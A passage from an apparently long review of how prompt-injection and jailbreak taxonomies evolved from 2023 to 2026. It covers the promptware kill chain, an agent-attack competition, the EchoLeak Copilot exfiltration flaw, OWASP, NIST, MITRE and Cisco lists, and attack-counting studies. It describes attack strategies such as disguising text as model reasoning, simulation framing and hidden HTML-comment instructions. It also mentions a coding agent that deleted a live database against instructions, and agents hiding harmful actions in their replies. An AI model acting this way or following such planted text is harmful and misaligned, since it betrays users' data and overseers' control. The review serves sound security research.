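|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% | Not applicable |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% | Not reported |
| TRACE with Self-Eval | 0% | 93.6% | Not reported |
| MINJA | 17.3% | Not reported | 93.2% |
| MINJA with Self-Eval | 0% | Not reported | 95.7% |

Under TRACE, the agent's unsafe plans more than tripled compared with no attack, but its final answers looked slightly safer. Self-Eval removed every harmful answer but left the plans and memories as bad as before. All the success rates are consistent with a test of 52 requests, so the apparent improvement under TRACE is a difference of one request. The increase in unsafe plans is far too large to dismiss in the same way. However, both models in the agent were small, and 75 percent of its task-related tool interactions were unsafe even without an attack, so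 a stronger agent might behave quite differently.

### Counting the stages of an attack

Brodt and colleagues dropped the idea of giving each attack one category. They borrowed the "kill chain" from computer security, where it means the sequence of stages in an intrusion, and called prompts that behave like malicious software "promptware". Their chain has seven stages:

- Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context.
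- Privilege escalation: the text gets the model to do something that its training or the application's instructions forbid.
- Reconnaissance: the model examines which data and tools are within reach.
- Persistence: the instructions survive beyond one exchange.
- Command and control: the compromised application keeps fetching new orders.
- Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
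- Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a money transfer.

An attack can skip or combine stages, and they present the chain as an aid to thinking rather than a rigid taxonomy. They code whole studies or incidents, which suits agents better than coding single prompts. In the chain, jailbreaking is one stage of a longer attack rather than an alternative to prompt injection. However, they equate jailbreaking with privilege escalation, and many of the cases they code at that stage only override an application's instructions, which makes them injections under the definitions used so far.

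They coded their 36 cases by stage. The averages in the last column follow from their counts.

| Period | Cases | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

No case reached six stages. The paper is inconsistent about how many cases had four or more stages, giving at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in the table. The table's count is the most reliable because it matches the coding of the individual cases.

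Brodt and colleagues describe a steady increase in the average number of stages. Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 average is based on three cases. From 2024 to the last period, the average rose by only 0.2 stages. The researchers also selected prominent cases, and complicated attacks may be more likely to become prominent.

The starting point also looks low. They code Greshake and colleagues' work as three stages, based on the attacks on Bing Chat and plugins. Greshake and colleagues also demonstrated persistence, remote control and spread by email in the mock application. Adding those would make six stages, more than any case in the dataset, though the demonstrations were separate and not one continuous attack. A list of attacks on live products could reasonably leave out mock applications, but this list includes an attack on a generic multi-agent system.

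The coding of persistence is also uncertain. A poisoned email or Slack message counts as persistent because the assistant may retrieve it again, but a poisoned web page does not, even though Bing Chat could retrieve it again too. If coders had also counted the web page as persistent, the two Bing Chat cases from 2023 would each have gained a stage. The stage counts suggest that live products now allow attacks that researchers could once show only in mock-ups, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast attacks became more complex.

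### From direct prompts to planted ones in public competitions

Every attack in the 2023 HackAPrompt competition was a direct injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition held in March and April 2025 in which people attacked agents across 44 scenarios, either by chatting with them or by planting instructions in data. The next competition in the series allowed only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

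The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as email, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a graphical interface. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. An attack usually succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply, though nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

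Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than the rates of harmful actions, because an attempt counted as a success only if the model's reply also hid the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply hid the attack in about 53 percent of those. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2 percent of attempts and hid the attack in 23.7 percent of those.

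These rates do not estimate the danger in ordinary use. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. The organizers also had some companies' protective filters turned off. On the other hand, each attack had only one turn to work, so the competition did not test gradual escalation against agents.

Dziemian and colleagues derived their categories from the attempts. One model tagged each attempt with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. Software grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, another model condensed the clusters, and the researchers settled on 27 strategies after inspecting the results by hand. Each attempt has an average of four final labels. The most successful strategy, with a success rate of 4.3 percent, was disguising text as the model's own reasoning.

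Only one strategy ranked among the three best for more than one kind of agent. Differences between the systems may explain this, but so may the scenarios' different goals and participants' choices about where to spend their effort. One template worked much more widely, succeeding with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, similar to what Shen and colleagues called "virtualization" in 2023. All 63 successful versions came from one participant, so the count is weak evidence of how common the approach is.

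Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, has kept running it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds from the last quarter of 2025 to August 2026. These may eventually allow comparisons over time, but the organizers planned new scenarios and models for each round, so a change in the mix of strategies will be hard to attribute to attackers alone.

### EchoLeak

The best-known indirect injection against a live product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a user's email and documents. An outsider could send the user an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions and expose private data from its context. The user did not have to click anything, so reports called the attack "zero-click". Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that security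 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished a fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11.

According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the EchoLeak flaw in the wild. EchoLeak is therefore evidence only that such an attack could work on a widely used product.

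Each group that examined the EchoLeak flaw classified it differently. Microsoft called it "AI command injection", as SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. Aim Labs called the technique an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text led the model to use data outside its proper scope. Brodt and colleagues coded four stages and counted persistence among them because the email stays in the mailbox. *The Chronos Vulnerability* uses the flaw as the case study for a taxonomy of memory attacks, although the attack didn't need to put anything in Copilot's long-term memory. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) matches the attack's steps to several standard security lists.

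Under the rule that separates output from action, one coder could reasonably call EchoLeak a harmful output and another a harmful action. Copilot wrote an answer, and the software that displayed it made the outside connection that sent the data, so Copilot did not have to call a tool. Iyer and colleagues list information exfiltration as a separate target but include no category for indirect injection under it, even though they credit two agent benchmarks with testing the two together. Under Mia and colleagues' rule, EchoLeak is a jailbreak only if the attack got past an explicit safety policy.

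Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, saw the attack as an extended version of one already found in a dozen products. In his account, the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. These are all properties of the system that don't depend on how the attacker words the email.

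## How did the standard lists change from one edition to the next?

Security teams and auditors often work from lists that a single organization publishes and revises. One widely used list is the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications, which the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes for free.

Successive editions of one list are easier to compare than papers by different authors. Liu's group and Wei's group divided attacks differently in 2023, but they were asking different questions. OWASP's list has kept the same purpose, intended readers and number of entries, and OWASP usually explains why it renamed or moved an entry.

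The editions still differ in ways that affect the comparison. OWASP (2024) says a larger and more diverse group contributed to the second edition than to the first. For the third edition, the project changed how it ranks risks and left some risks of autonomous agents to a separate list. The document also grew from 46 pages to 122, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Citadelo, a security-testing firm.

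The edition names can also be misleading about release dates. The first version came out in August 2023 and was revised that October. The "2025" edition came out on November 18, 2024, so anything new in it dates from 2024. OWASP (2026) dates the latest edition August 3, 2026.

### Three editions, entry by entry

Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, matched the entries across the three editions. The ranks in the table below come from that comparison, and the last column summarizes how each entry's scope changed.

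| Entry in 2026 | 2023 rank | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Changes to the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | New definition in each edition |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | Now treats logs, reasoning traces and tool-call arguments as places where data can leak |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Expanded for agents; took in part of "insecure plugin design", seventh in 2023 |
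| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Took in the rest of "insecure plugin design"; later added substituted model files |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Widened from training data to every stage at which a system takes in data |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Formerly "model denial of service"; now covers cost and model theft, which was tenth in 2023 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Formerly "overreliance" |
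| Hidden context exposure | None | 7 | 8 | Formerly "system prompt leakage" |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | None | 8 | 9 | Added in the 2025 edition |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Now covers insecure code from AI assistants and displays that fetch links automatically |

Between the first two editions, OWASP removed two entries and added two. Between the second and third, it kept all ten entries, renaming one and reordering eight. But Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents with memory and tools had become the norm by 2026.

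The format partly explains why the headings stayed the same. Adding an entry to a top ten means removing or merging others. According to Respan, OWASP put several newer risks inside existing entries because small new categories would have fragmented the list. For example, it put subverting a model through fine-tuning under data and model poisoning. The number of new headings is therefore a poor measure of how much the field changed.

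In the 2025 edition, OWASP warned of cross-modal attacks, which hide instructions in an image or audio file, and gave an example with an image. It expanded the topic in the 2026 prompt injection entry, although Respan describes these attacks as new to that entry.

Ranks have a similar weakness because one entry can rise only if others fall. In 2026, three entries climbed a total of nine places and five fell by the same total. Improper output handling fell the most, even though its scope grew. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, attributed the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, not to output handling becoming safe. Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. Invicti, another security vendor, says in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that excessive agency rose the most, but it rose only three.

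### An old attack under a new heading

The crosswalk marks system prompt leakage as new in the 2025 edition, but the attack is older. Perez and Ribeiro named prompt leaking in 2022, and OWASP covered it in 2023 under prompt injection. That year's prompt injection entry, *LLM01*, defined direct injection as overwriting or revealing the system prompt, and one of its scenarios had an attacker ask a model to repeat its instructions.

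OWASP said it added the separate entry because contributors had asked for it and recent incidents had shown that developers could not count on system prompts staying secret. So the new heading reflected greater concern about an attack that had already been known for about two years.

The other addition that year, vector and embedding weaknesses, is better evidence that categories follow system features. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text's meaning, and many applications retrieve documents by comparing these lists. OWASP added the entry after its community asked for guidance on securing this kind of retrieval, which had become a core practice. Some of the weaknesses need no injected instruction. For example, when several customers share one database, a search can return a document belonging to the wrong customer, which could not happen in an application without such a search.

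In 2026, OWASP widened its system prompt leakage entry into hidden context exposure. The 2025 entry covered the system prompt, which is *s* in the notation *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩. The new entry also covers part of *d*, because it includes anything else the application puts in the context window without showing it to the user, such as tool descriptions, retrieved policy documents and workflow rules.

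The wider entry suits agents because leaked tool descriptions show an attacker what an agent can do, which can help the attacker exploit the agent's excessive permissions. According to Invicti, OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, with a severity that ranges from informational to critical. The entry fell from seventh to eighth, but its definition also broadened, so the two ranks don't measure the same risk.

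### Excessive agency was there from the start

OWASP's main category for agents, excessive agency, dates from 2023, when it ranked eighth on the list. Developers were then connecting models to plugins, and that year's prompt injection entry already described a web page whose hidden text made a model delete a user's email. OWASP considered tools and outside data when most researchers were sorting prompts typed into ChatGPT, probably because it was writing for people who build applications.

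The spread of agents probably explains the entry's later rise better than it explains why the entry was first created. OWASP said it expanded the entry for 2025 because agents were giving models more autonomy, and it moved the entry to sixth place. The entry rose to third in 2026. Agents therefore seem to have changed the importance of this category more than they changed the set of categories.

Excessive agency, though, is a weakness in an application rather than an attack. It lets a model's output lead to harmful actions, whatever caused that output. OWASP names three causes: tools that do more than the task needs, permissions that are too broad, and actions that nobody has to approve. Citadelo's example is an email summarizer that can also send messages. It could send a harmful message because of an attacker's hidden instruction or the model's own mistake.

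The rest of the list mixes axes in the same way. Prompt injection and poisoning are things attackers do, disclosure and misinformation are results, and improper output handling is a flaw in the surrounding software. One incident can therefore belong under several headings, as EchoLeak would under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling.

### What counts as prompt injection?

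Prompt injection has stayed in first place, but OWASP has defined it differently each time.

OWASP's 2023 definition of prompt injection required that an attacker use crafted input to make the model carry out the attacker's intentions. OWASP used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection, which it described in terms of the system prompt. The definition did not involve safety training.

OWASP's 2025 definition of prompt injection no longer required an attacker. It covered user prompts that alter a model's behavior in unintended ways, even by accident. Jailbreaking became a form of prompt injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. The term "user prompts" was awkward because the entry also covered instructions in websites and files.

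For 2026, OWASP broadened its definition of prompt injection from "user prompts" to input of any kind. Respan lists retrieved content, tool output, images, audio, the model's intermediate reasoning and persistent memory among the possible sources. Input counts as prompt injection if it alters the model's behavior in ways the application's developer did not intend. Jailbreaking is now the subset of direct injection in which the attacker tries to make the model violate its safety protocols.

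A coder who applied these definitions literally would label the same four cases differently:

| Case | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user tells a translation app to ignore its instructions | Direct injection, also called jailbreaking | Direct injection | Direct injection |
| A user gets a forbidden answer through role-play from a model with no system prompt | No clear place | Direct injection and jailbreak | Direct injection and jailbreak |
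| Hidden text in a document makes an assistant write forbidden material | Indirect injection | Indirect injection and jailbreak | Indirect injection |
| A job applicant unknowingly gives a model text containing an employer's hidden instruction | No clear place | Unintentional injection | Injection |

In the last case, which comes from the 2025 edition, the employer had planted the instruction as a way to identify applications written by AI. Anyone tallying "jailbreaks" from this table would drop the first case after 2023, add the second, and count the third only under the 2025 definition, even if attackers had changed nothing.

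### Votes and incidents

The first two editions relied on expert judgment. OWASP described using brainstorming sessions, voting and feedback from practitioners for the 2025 edition. In 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records. Of those records, 6,639 (86 percent) had enough detail to sort.

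The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter. If *V* is an entry's score in the vote and *I* is its score in the incident record, the combined score is

*S* = 0.75*V* + 0.25*I*

As an invented example, suppose both scores run from 0 to 100. An entry that scores 100 from voters and 5 from incident data gets a combined score of 76. An entry with 20 and 95 gets 39, just ahead of one with 40 and 20, which gets 35. Incident data can reorder entries whose votes are fairly close, but can't easily displace a clear favorite. Project leaders chose this balance so that a single noisy year of data could not outweigh the practitioners' votes.

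Prompt injection depended on that protection because it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, which cites the OWASP document. The project must therefore have sorted incidents into more than the ten categories it published.

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the count would also be low if victims rarely noticed injections, or if the classifiers filed successful injections under the data leaks they caused. Wilson's view only partly fits OWASP's explanation. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them, though teams may still be limiting the damage with controls outside the model.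 Records of blocked attempts would help distinguish between these possibilities.

Citadelo concludes that successful injections in production are becoming rarer, but one edition's incident count can't establish a trend when earlier editions had no comparable count.

Misinformation had the opposite pattern. Voters put it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by recorded incidents, and it finished seventh. It had been ninth in 2025, when incidents did not count toward the ranking. Much of its rise probably came from the new method, so the rise is weak evidence that the risk grew between editions.

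The rise of excessive agency is more convincing. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who considers it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. Invicti and Citadelo instead report that the document names sensitive information disclosure as the closest match between the two. But by all these accounts, both the expert vote and the incidents supported moving excessive agency up, so the new weighting is unlikely to be the main reason for its rise. Comparing the 2025 ranks with the 2026 vote alone would show how much the new weighting contributed.

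Some practitioners also question whether the high rank justifies restricting AI systems' agency. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that an AI system needs a good deal of agency to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave an organization less secure. He disputes the remedy more than the evidence that agents cause damage.

### Why did agents get their own list?

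In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with entries numbered ASI01 to ASI10. OWASP's 2026 LLM list defines the boundary between the two lists. The LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that takes actions, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and effects on other systems. OWASP recommends reading both because many incidents fall on the boundary.

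Several agentic entries extend familiar ideas. "Agent goal hijack" resembles the goal hijacking that Perez and Ribeiro described in 2022, and the agentic list has its own supply chain entry. Memory and context poisoning, ASI06, overlaps with the 2026 LLM list, which includes persistent memory as one source of prompt injection, so an instruction planted in an assistant's memory fits both lists. Other agentic entries, such as insecure communication between agents and cascading failures, describe problems that a single chatbot could not have.

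OWASP separates its LLM and agentic lists by the role of the model, not by how an attacker builds the text. The same malicious email could fall under the LLM list when a summarizer reads it and under the agentic list when an agent acts on it. The split is good evidence that OWASP's contributors saw agents as a different kind of system to secure, but much weaker evidence about whether attackers needed new ways to build their text.

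A second list also had the practical advantage of adding ten agent risks without displacing any older ones, and OWASP can revise the two lists on separate schedules. The separation isn't complete, though, because excessive agency stayed on the LLM list and rose to third even after agents had their own list. Someone who tracked changes through the LLM list alone would find no new agent entries in 2026 and miss the ten on the agent list.

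### NIST, MITRE and Cisco

NIST handled agents more conservatively in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The editions of January 2024 and March 2025 both have headings for supply chain attacks, attacks through the user's own prompts and indirect prompt injection. The newer edition added a section on the security of agents but did not make attacks on agents a separate class. According to that section, existing attacks such as indirect injection can do more damage when a model has tools.

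NIST also renamed the 2024 edition's "direct prompt injection" to "direct prompting attacks" and the attacker's goal of "abuse" to "misuse". The first change lets NIST discuss jailbreaks typed by a user without calling all of them injections. OWASP had taken the opposite approach a few months earlier, when it classified jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalog of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS has no fixed length, so MITRE can add techniques without removing others. By the end of 2025 it had added techniques specific to agents, including poisoning an agent's context and stealing data through its tools, and had kept prompt injection. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* describes injection as a technique attackers may use to gain a foothold before the later steps of an operation,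 much as Brodt and colleagues do in their kill chain. MITRE can therefore describe an attack on an agent as a new sequence of steps that includes an existing technique.

The networking company Cisco made larger changes to its taxonomy. Its *Evolving With Agentic Risk* describes the second version, released nine months after the first. The first version put prompt injection under "goal hijacking" and treated jailbreaking as a separate objective. Cisco merged the two because researchers disagreed about where to put difficult cases, and the overlap produced poor labels for its detectors. The labels for lower-level techniques still show where the input came from.

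Cisco then added an objective called agentic autonomy failures, with three techniques and eight subtechniques. The techniques are excessive agency, goal drift and reward hacking (pursuing the appearance of success, for example by gaming a metric). None requires an attacker. One of Cisco's examples is a coding agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 after repeated instructions not to make changes. If a user, a document or a tool response had diverted the agent, Cisco would classify the case as goal hijacking.

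This addition reflects the spread of agents, but it concerns AI failures more than jailbreaks. Counting every new agent category as a new attack would therefore overstate how much attackers' methods had changed.

Cisco's second version reused the code OB-002, which meant jailbreaking in the first version, for the new objective of agentic autonomy failures. OWASP's LLM06 also changed meaning, from sensitive information disclosure in 2023 to excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. Respan therefore advises testers to record the edition along with the code.

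Lists can also use the same name for different risks. OWASP uses "excessive agency" to mean that an application gives a model more power than it needs, while Cisco uses it to mean that an agent exceeds the authority it was given. If an injected email tricks an assistant into using a permission it should never have had, the attack involves excessive agency under OWASP's definition, but Cisco would call it goal hijacking. An agent that has suitably narrow permissions but gets around them on its own would fit only Cisco's definition.

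## How much has the mix of attacks changed, and do the systems explain it?

The standard lists show which risks a few organizations considered most urgent. For their May 2026 taxonomy, Iyer and colleagues used a broader measure by counting the attacks that researchers publish. They found a clear shift away from attacks that only make a model write forbidden text. Attacks that make a system act account for more than half of that shift. But we can't tell from the count how much of the change comes from the spread of agents and how much from researchers' growing interest in them.

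### How Iyer and colleagues counted attacks

Iyer and colleagues studied 932 papers, dated from 2023 to April 10, 2026, about attacks on models in use, not tampering with their training. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to list every named attack from each paper and note whether the paper introduced it or took it from earlier work. This produced 6,366 mentions. After merging different names for the same attack, they had 2,521 distinct attacks, which they call unique attack groups.

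They then matched the groups to 507 categories, the lowest level of their taxonomy. Software matched identical names first, then similar ones, and Gemini placed the remaining groups by comparing descriptions. After a manual review, the team dropped 161 groups that fit no category, mostly because they were umbrella terms or fell outside the study's scope. The papers contained at least one attack for 401 of the categories. The other 106 categories came from reasoning about possible threats.

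Every category has one of four targets: safety bypass (harmful text), system and tool hijacking (harmful actions), information theft, or service disruption.

Safety bypass fell from 92 percent of the unique groups in the second half of 2023 to 74 percent in the first half of 2026. Hijacking rose from 5 to 16 percent over the same period, gaining about 11 of the 18 points that safety bypass lost. The other two targets together must therefore have grown from about 3 to about 10 percent.

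The paper contains two other figures for safety bypass that are easy to confuse with these.

| Share held by safety bypass | What counts once | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 74% of categories | Each of the 507 categories, however many attacks it holds | Whole corpus |
| 92%, later 74%, of unique groups | Each distinct attack | Second half of 2023, first half of 2026 |
| 84% of mentions | Each appearance of an attack in a paper | Whole corpus |

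The 74 percent figure appears twice by coincidence. The measures differ because some attacks are discussed in far more papers than others. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply, appears in 376 papers, so it adds hundreds of mentions but only one group. Categories also vary in size, and the one for images altered to mislead a model holds 126 groups.

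The paper counts 253 mentions in the second half of 2023 and 1,752 in the first half of 2026, so a falling share doesn't mean that researchers lost interest in jailbreaks. Multiplying each group's share by these totals gives a rough count of its mentions.

| | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 253 | 1,752 |
| Safety bypass, at 92% and 74% | 233 | 1,296 |
| Hijacking, at 5% and 16% | 13 | 280 |

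The last two rows are illustrations, because they apply percentages of groups to numbers of mentions. But the number of safety-bypass groups almost certainly rose. Their share fell from 92 to 74 percent, so their number could have fallen only if the total number of groups had grown by less than 24 percent (92 ÷ 74 = 1.24). Mentions grew almost sevenfold, and papers' claims to have introduced a new attack grew more than fivefold, from 68 to 357.

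### Could the method have produced the trend?

Labeling errors probably didn't cause the change in the mix of attacks. Two experts checked 200 of the placements that Gemini had made from descriptions. The paper reports an accuracy of 92 percent, but the experts' acceptance rates were 92 and 72 percent, so the accuracy figure seems to come from the more lenient expert. In a related check of 115 attacks, the experts chose the same category 70 percent of the time, and most of their disagreements arose because one wanted a more specific category in the same branch.

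The trend depends only on the target, which is easier to agree on. When Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, relabeled the same 200 attacks, it matched Gemini's category for 63 percent of them and Gemini's target for 94.5 percent. Only six attacks moved between safety bypass and hijacking. Errors at that rate could produce an 18-point change only if they ran in different directions in different years.

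Extraction was less complete. A reviewer read 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to count. Gemini had found 76 of them, and all nine it missed were lesser-known attacks. The count may therefore be slow to include new types of attack, and Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that it would not reveal a category the model consistently overlooked.

Inconsistent naming is a more serious problem for counting attacks. GCG alone had 29 different names or spellings in the corpus, so a count that failed to merge them would treat one attack as 29. Older attacks have had more time to be given new names, which could inflate the count for safety bypass in particular. Still, the effect would have to be very large to create the trend. If safety bypass had really made up only 74 percent of attacks in 2023, researchers would have had to count each safety-bypass attack about four times, and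 every other attack once, to get 92 percent.

Iyer and colleagues also built the categories after the attacks appeared, using the whole corpus. Attacks from 2023 and 2026 were labeled under the same definitions, so a change in what "jailbreak" meant can't explain the shift. But because about a third of the papers date from 2026, the categories probably fit recent work best. Few authors in 2023 had reason to say whether an attack would work through text or through an action, and their descriptions may not always make this clear.

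The selection of papers is the weakest part of the measurement. The corpus has three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026, even though collection stopped on April 10. (The paper's table of mentions has 259 for the later period, perhaps because it leaves out papers that yielded no usable attack.) Starting the comparison in the second half of 2023 avoids the worst of the imbalance but leaves out the months when Greshake and colleagues published their taxonomy of indirect injection.

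Even hijacking's starting share of 5 percent is uncertain. That period has 253 mentions, so 5 percent of its groups is at most about 13 attacks. If the corpus missed a few papers containing another 13, the true starting share would have been nearly 10 percent.

The corpus may have gaps. Its papers came from Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database*, a public collection run by a company that makes software for testing AI applications. According to the database's page, new papers wait in a queue until a person approves them, and recent ones may be missing. The page gives no rules for which papers belong. Iyer and colleagues compared the corpus with the references of an independent survey of agent security. The corpus contained eight of the 26 attack papers in those references that fell within the database's scope.

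They point out that other papers in the corpus describe the techniques from all 18 missing papers. This suggests that the list of categories is sound, because one description is enough to put a technique on it. It offers much less support for the shares, which depend on how many attacks of each type the corpus contains. Since the survey was about agents, the corpus may contain too few attacks on agents. How that would affect the trend depends on when the missing papers appeared.

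The likeliest reading is that the shift is real within this collection, and that its size in the wider literature is uncertain.

### How much do taxonomies differ within one year?

A difference between the taxonomies of 2023 and 2026 is evidence of a change in the mix of attacks only if it is larger than the differences among taxonomies written at the same time, which are large. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), which appeared in the same month as Iyer and colleagues' paper, proposed sorting harmful prompts by the kind of cyberattack they would assist, such as phishing or denial of service. Its scheme would class a role-play that gets a model to write a phishing email as phishing, whereas Iyer and colleagues would class it as a safety bypass.

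Other taxonomies followed within months. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) divides an injection into parts by function, because earlier taxonomies had classified whole campaigns, techniques or stages of an operation. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards. It covers only single messages and gives each attack one label. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect injections by nine properties with two values each, which gives 512 possible combinations. Some of these properties depend on the user's task or the system's rules, so the same text can receive different labels in different applications.

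| Scheme | Date | What it sorts by | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues | May 2026 | Target, and the defense an attack gets past | Models and agents |
| *The Art of the Jailbreak* | May 2026 | Type of cyberattack | Models |
| *SoK*, by Hong, Wu and colleagues | July 2026 | Attacker's access, then technique | Mainly models |
| *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* | August 2026 | Parts of the injection | Applications and agents |
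| *SoK*, by Damianakis and Psounis | October 2026 | Construction | Models and agents |
| *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* | October 2026 | Way of bypassing safeguards | Models |
| Chang and colleagues | November 2026 | Nine properties of attack, task and system | Agents |

These schemes classify the same attack differently. For example, a web page might contain an instruction in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but an agent can read. Chang and colleagues would record that the text is hidden. Damianakis and Psounis would treat the hiding as delivery and label only the wording. Iyer and colleagues would classify the attack as indirect injection, and also as hijacking if it makes the agent act. Hong and colleagues mention poisoned retrieval sources and permissive tool use under "defensive mechanism bypass", along with attacks in languages that the safeguards cover poorly.

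Damianakis and Psounis compare 29 earlier taxonomies and note what each one sorts by. The six from 2022 and 2023 use six different criteria or combinations of criteria: goals, threats, patterns of pretense, causes of failure, techniques and the components of an attack. The 11 that they date to 2026 are just as varied, with criteria including the attacker's access, how an attack spreads, and its stage in a longer operation. The criteria differ about as much within a year as between years, so comparing one taxonomy from 2023 with one from 2026 shows very little about how taxonomies changed over time.

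The systems covered did change somewhat. Two of the six early schemes are labelled as dealing with applications or agents, compared with seven of the 11 from 2026. However, Perez and Ribeiro's scheme and the HackAPrompt list are labelled as covering models alone, although both concerned models working under a developer's instructions. Relabelling those two would raise the early figure to four of six and remove the increase. The remaining change is narrower, from applications that answer in text to agents that take actions.

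### Benchmarks for different systems at one date

A better test of the systems explanation compares different systems at the same date. Three widely used benchmarks, all released in 2024, make this possible. HarmBench tests whether chat models answer harmful requests. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether agents follow instructions planted in tool results.

Iyer and colleagues placed the benchmarks on a grid of the four targets by six techniques. They define each technique by the defense that would stop it. For example, obfuscation would fail against a model that could decode every disguise, and indirect injection would fail against one that perfectly separated outside data from instructions.

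| Benchmark | System | Target | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Chat models | Safety bypass | Obfuscation, persuasion, and to a lesser extent plain instructions and attacks through images |
| InjecAgent | Agents | Hijacking, information theft | Indirect injection |
| AgentDojo | Agents | Hijacking, information theft | Indirect injection |

Together, the benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells. In Iyer and colleagues' mapping, InjecAgent and AgentDojo occupy exactly the same cells, while HarmBench shares none with either. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that the three independently designed benchmarks have no overlap. The mapping fits the systems explanation better than that conclusion does, since the two teams that tested agents covered the same cells. Three more benchmarks for chat models, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, cover only cells that HarmBench already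 covered.

Much of this follows from what each benchmark was designed to test. HarmBench checks a model's text, so it can't contain hijacking under the rule that separates output from action. InjecAgent and AgentDojo put every attack in data that a tool returns, so all their attacks count as indirect injection. The grid would separate these benchmarks even if their attack texts were identical. The audit shows that the benchmarks differ in goal and delivery, which their designers chose in advance.

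The type of system explains less about how people write the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis labeled the attack templates in both agent benchmarks by how they are built. In AgentDojo, 94 percent of 36 templates include text made to look like it came from a more trusted source, compared with 20 percent of 105 templates in InjecAgent. Social engineering, such as a pretext for complying, appears in 89 percent of AgentDojo's templates and none of InjecAgent's. The two benchmarks date from the same year, test the same type of system and fill the same cells, yet their designers worded the attacks differently.

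Neither benchmark includes a template based on a fictional scenario, although role-play was the most familiar chatbot jailbreak. Such attacks can also work on agents. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analyzed, one template that framed the conversation as a simulation worked on nine models. The benchmarks' designers therefore seem to have left fiction out by choice.

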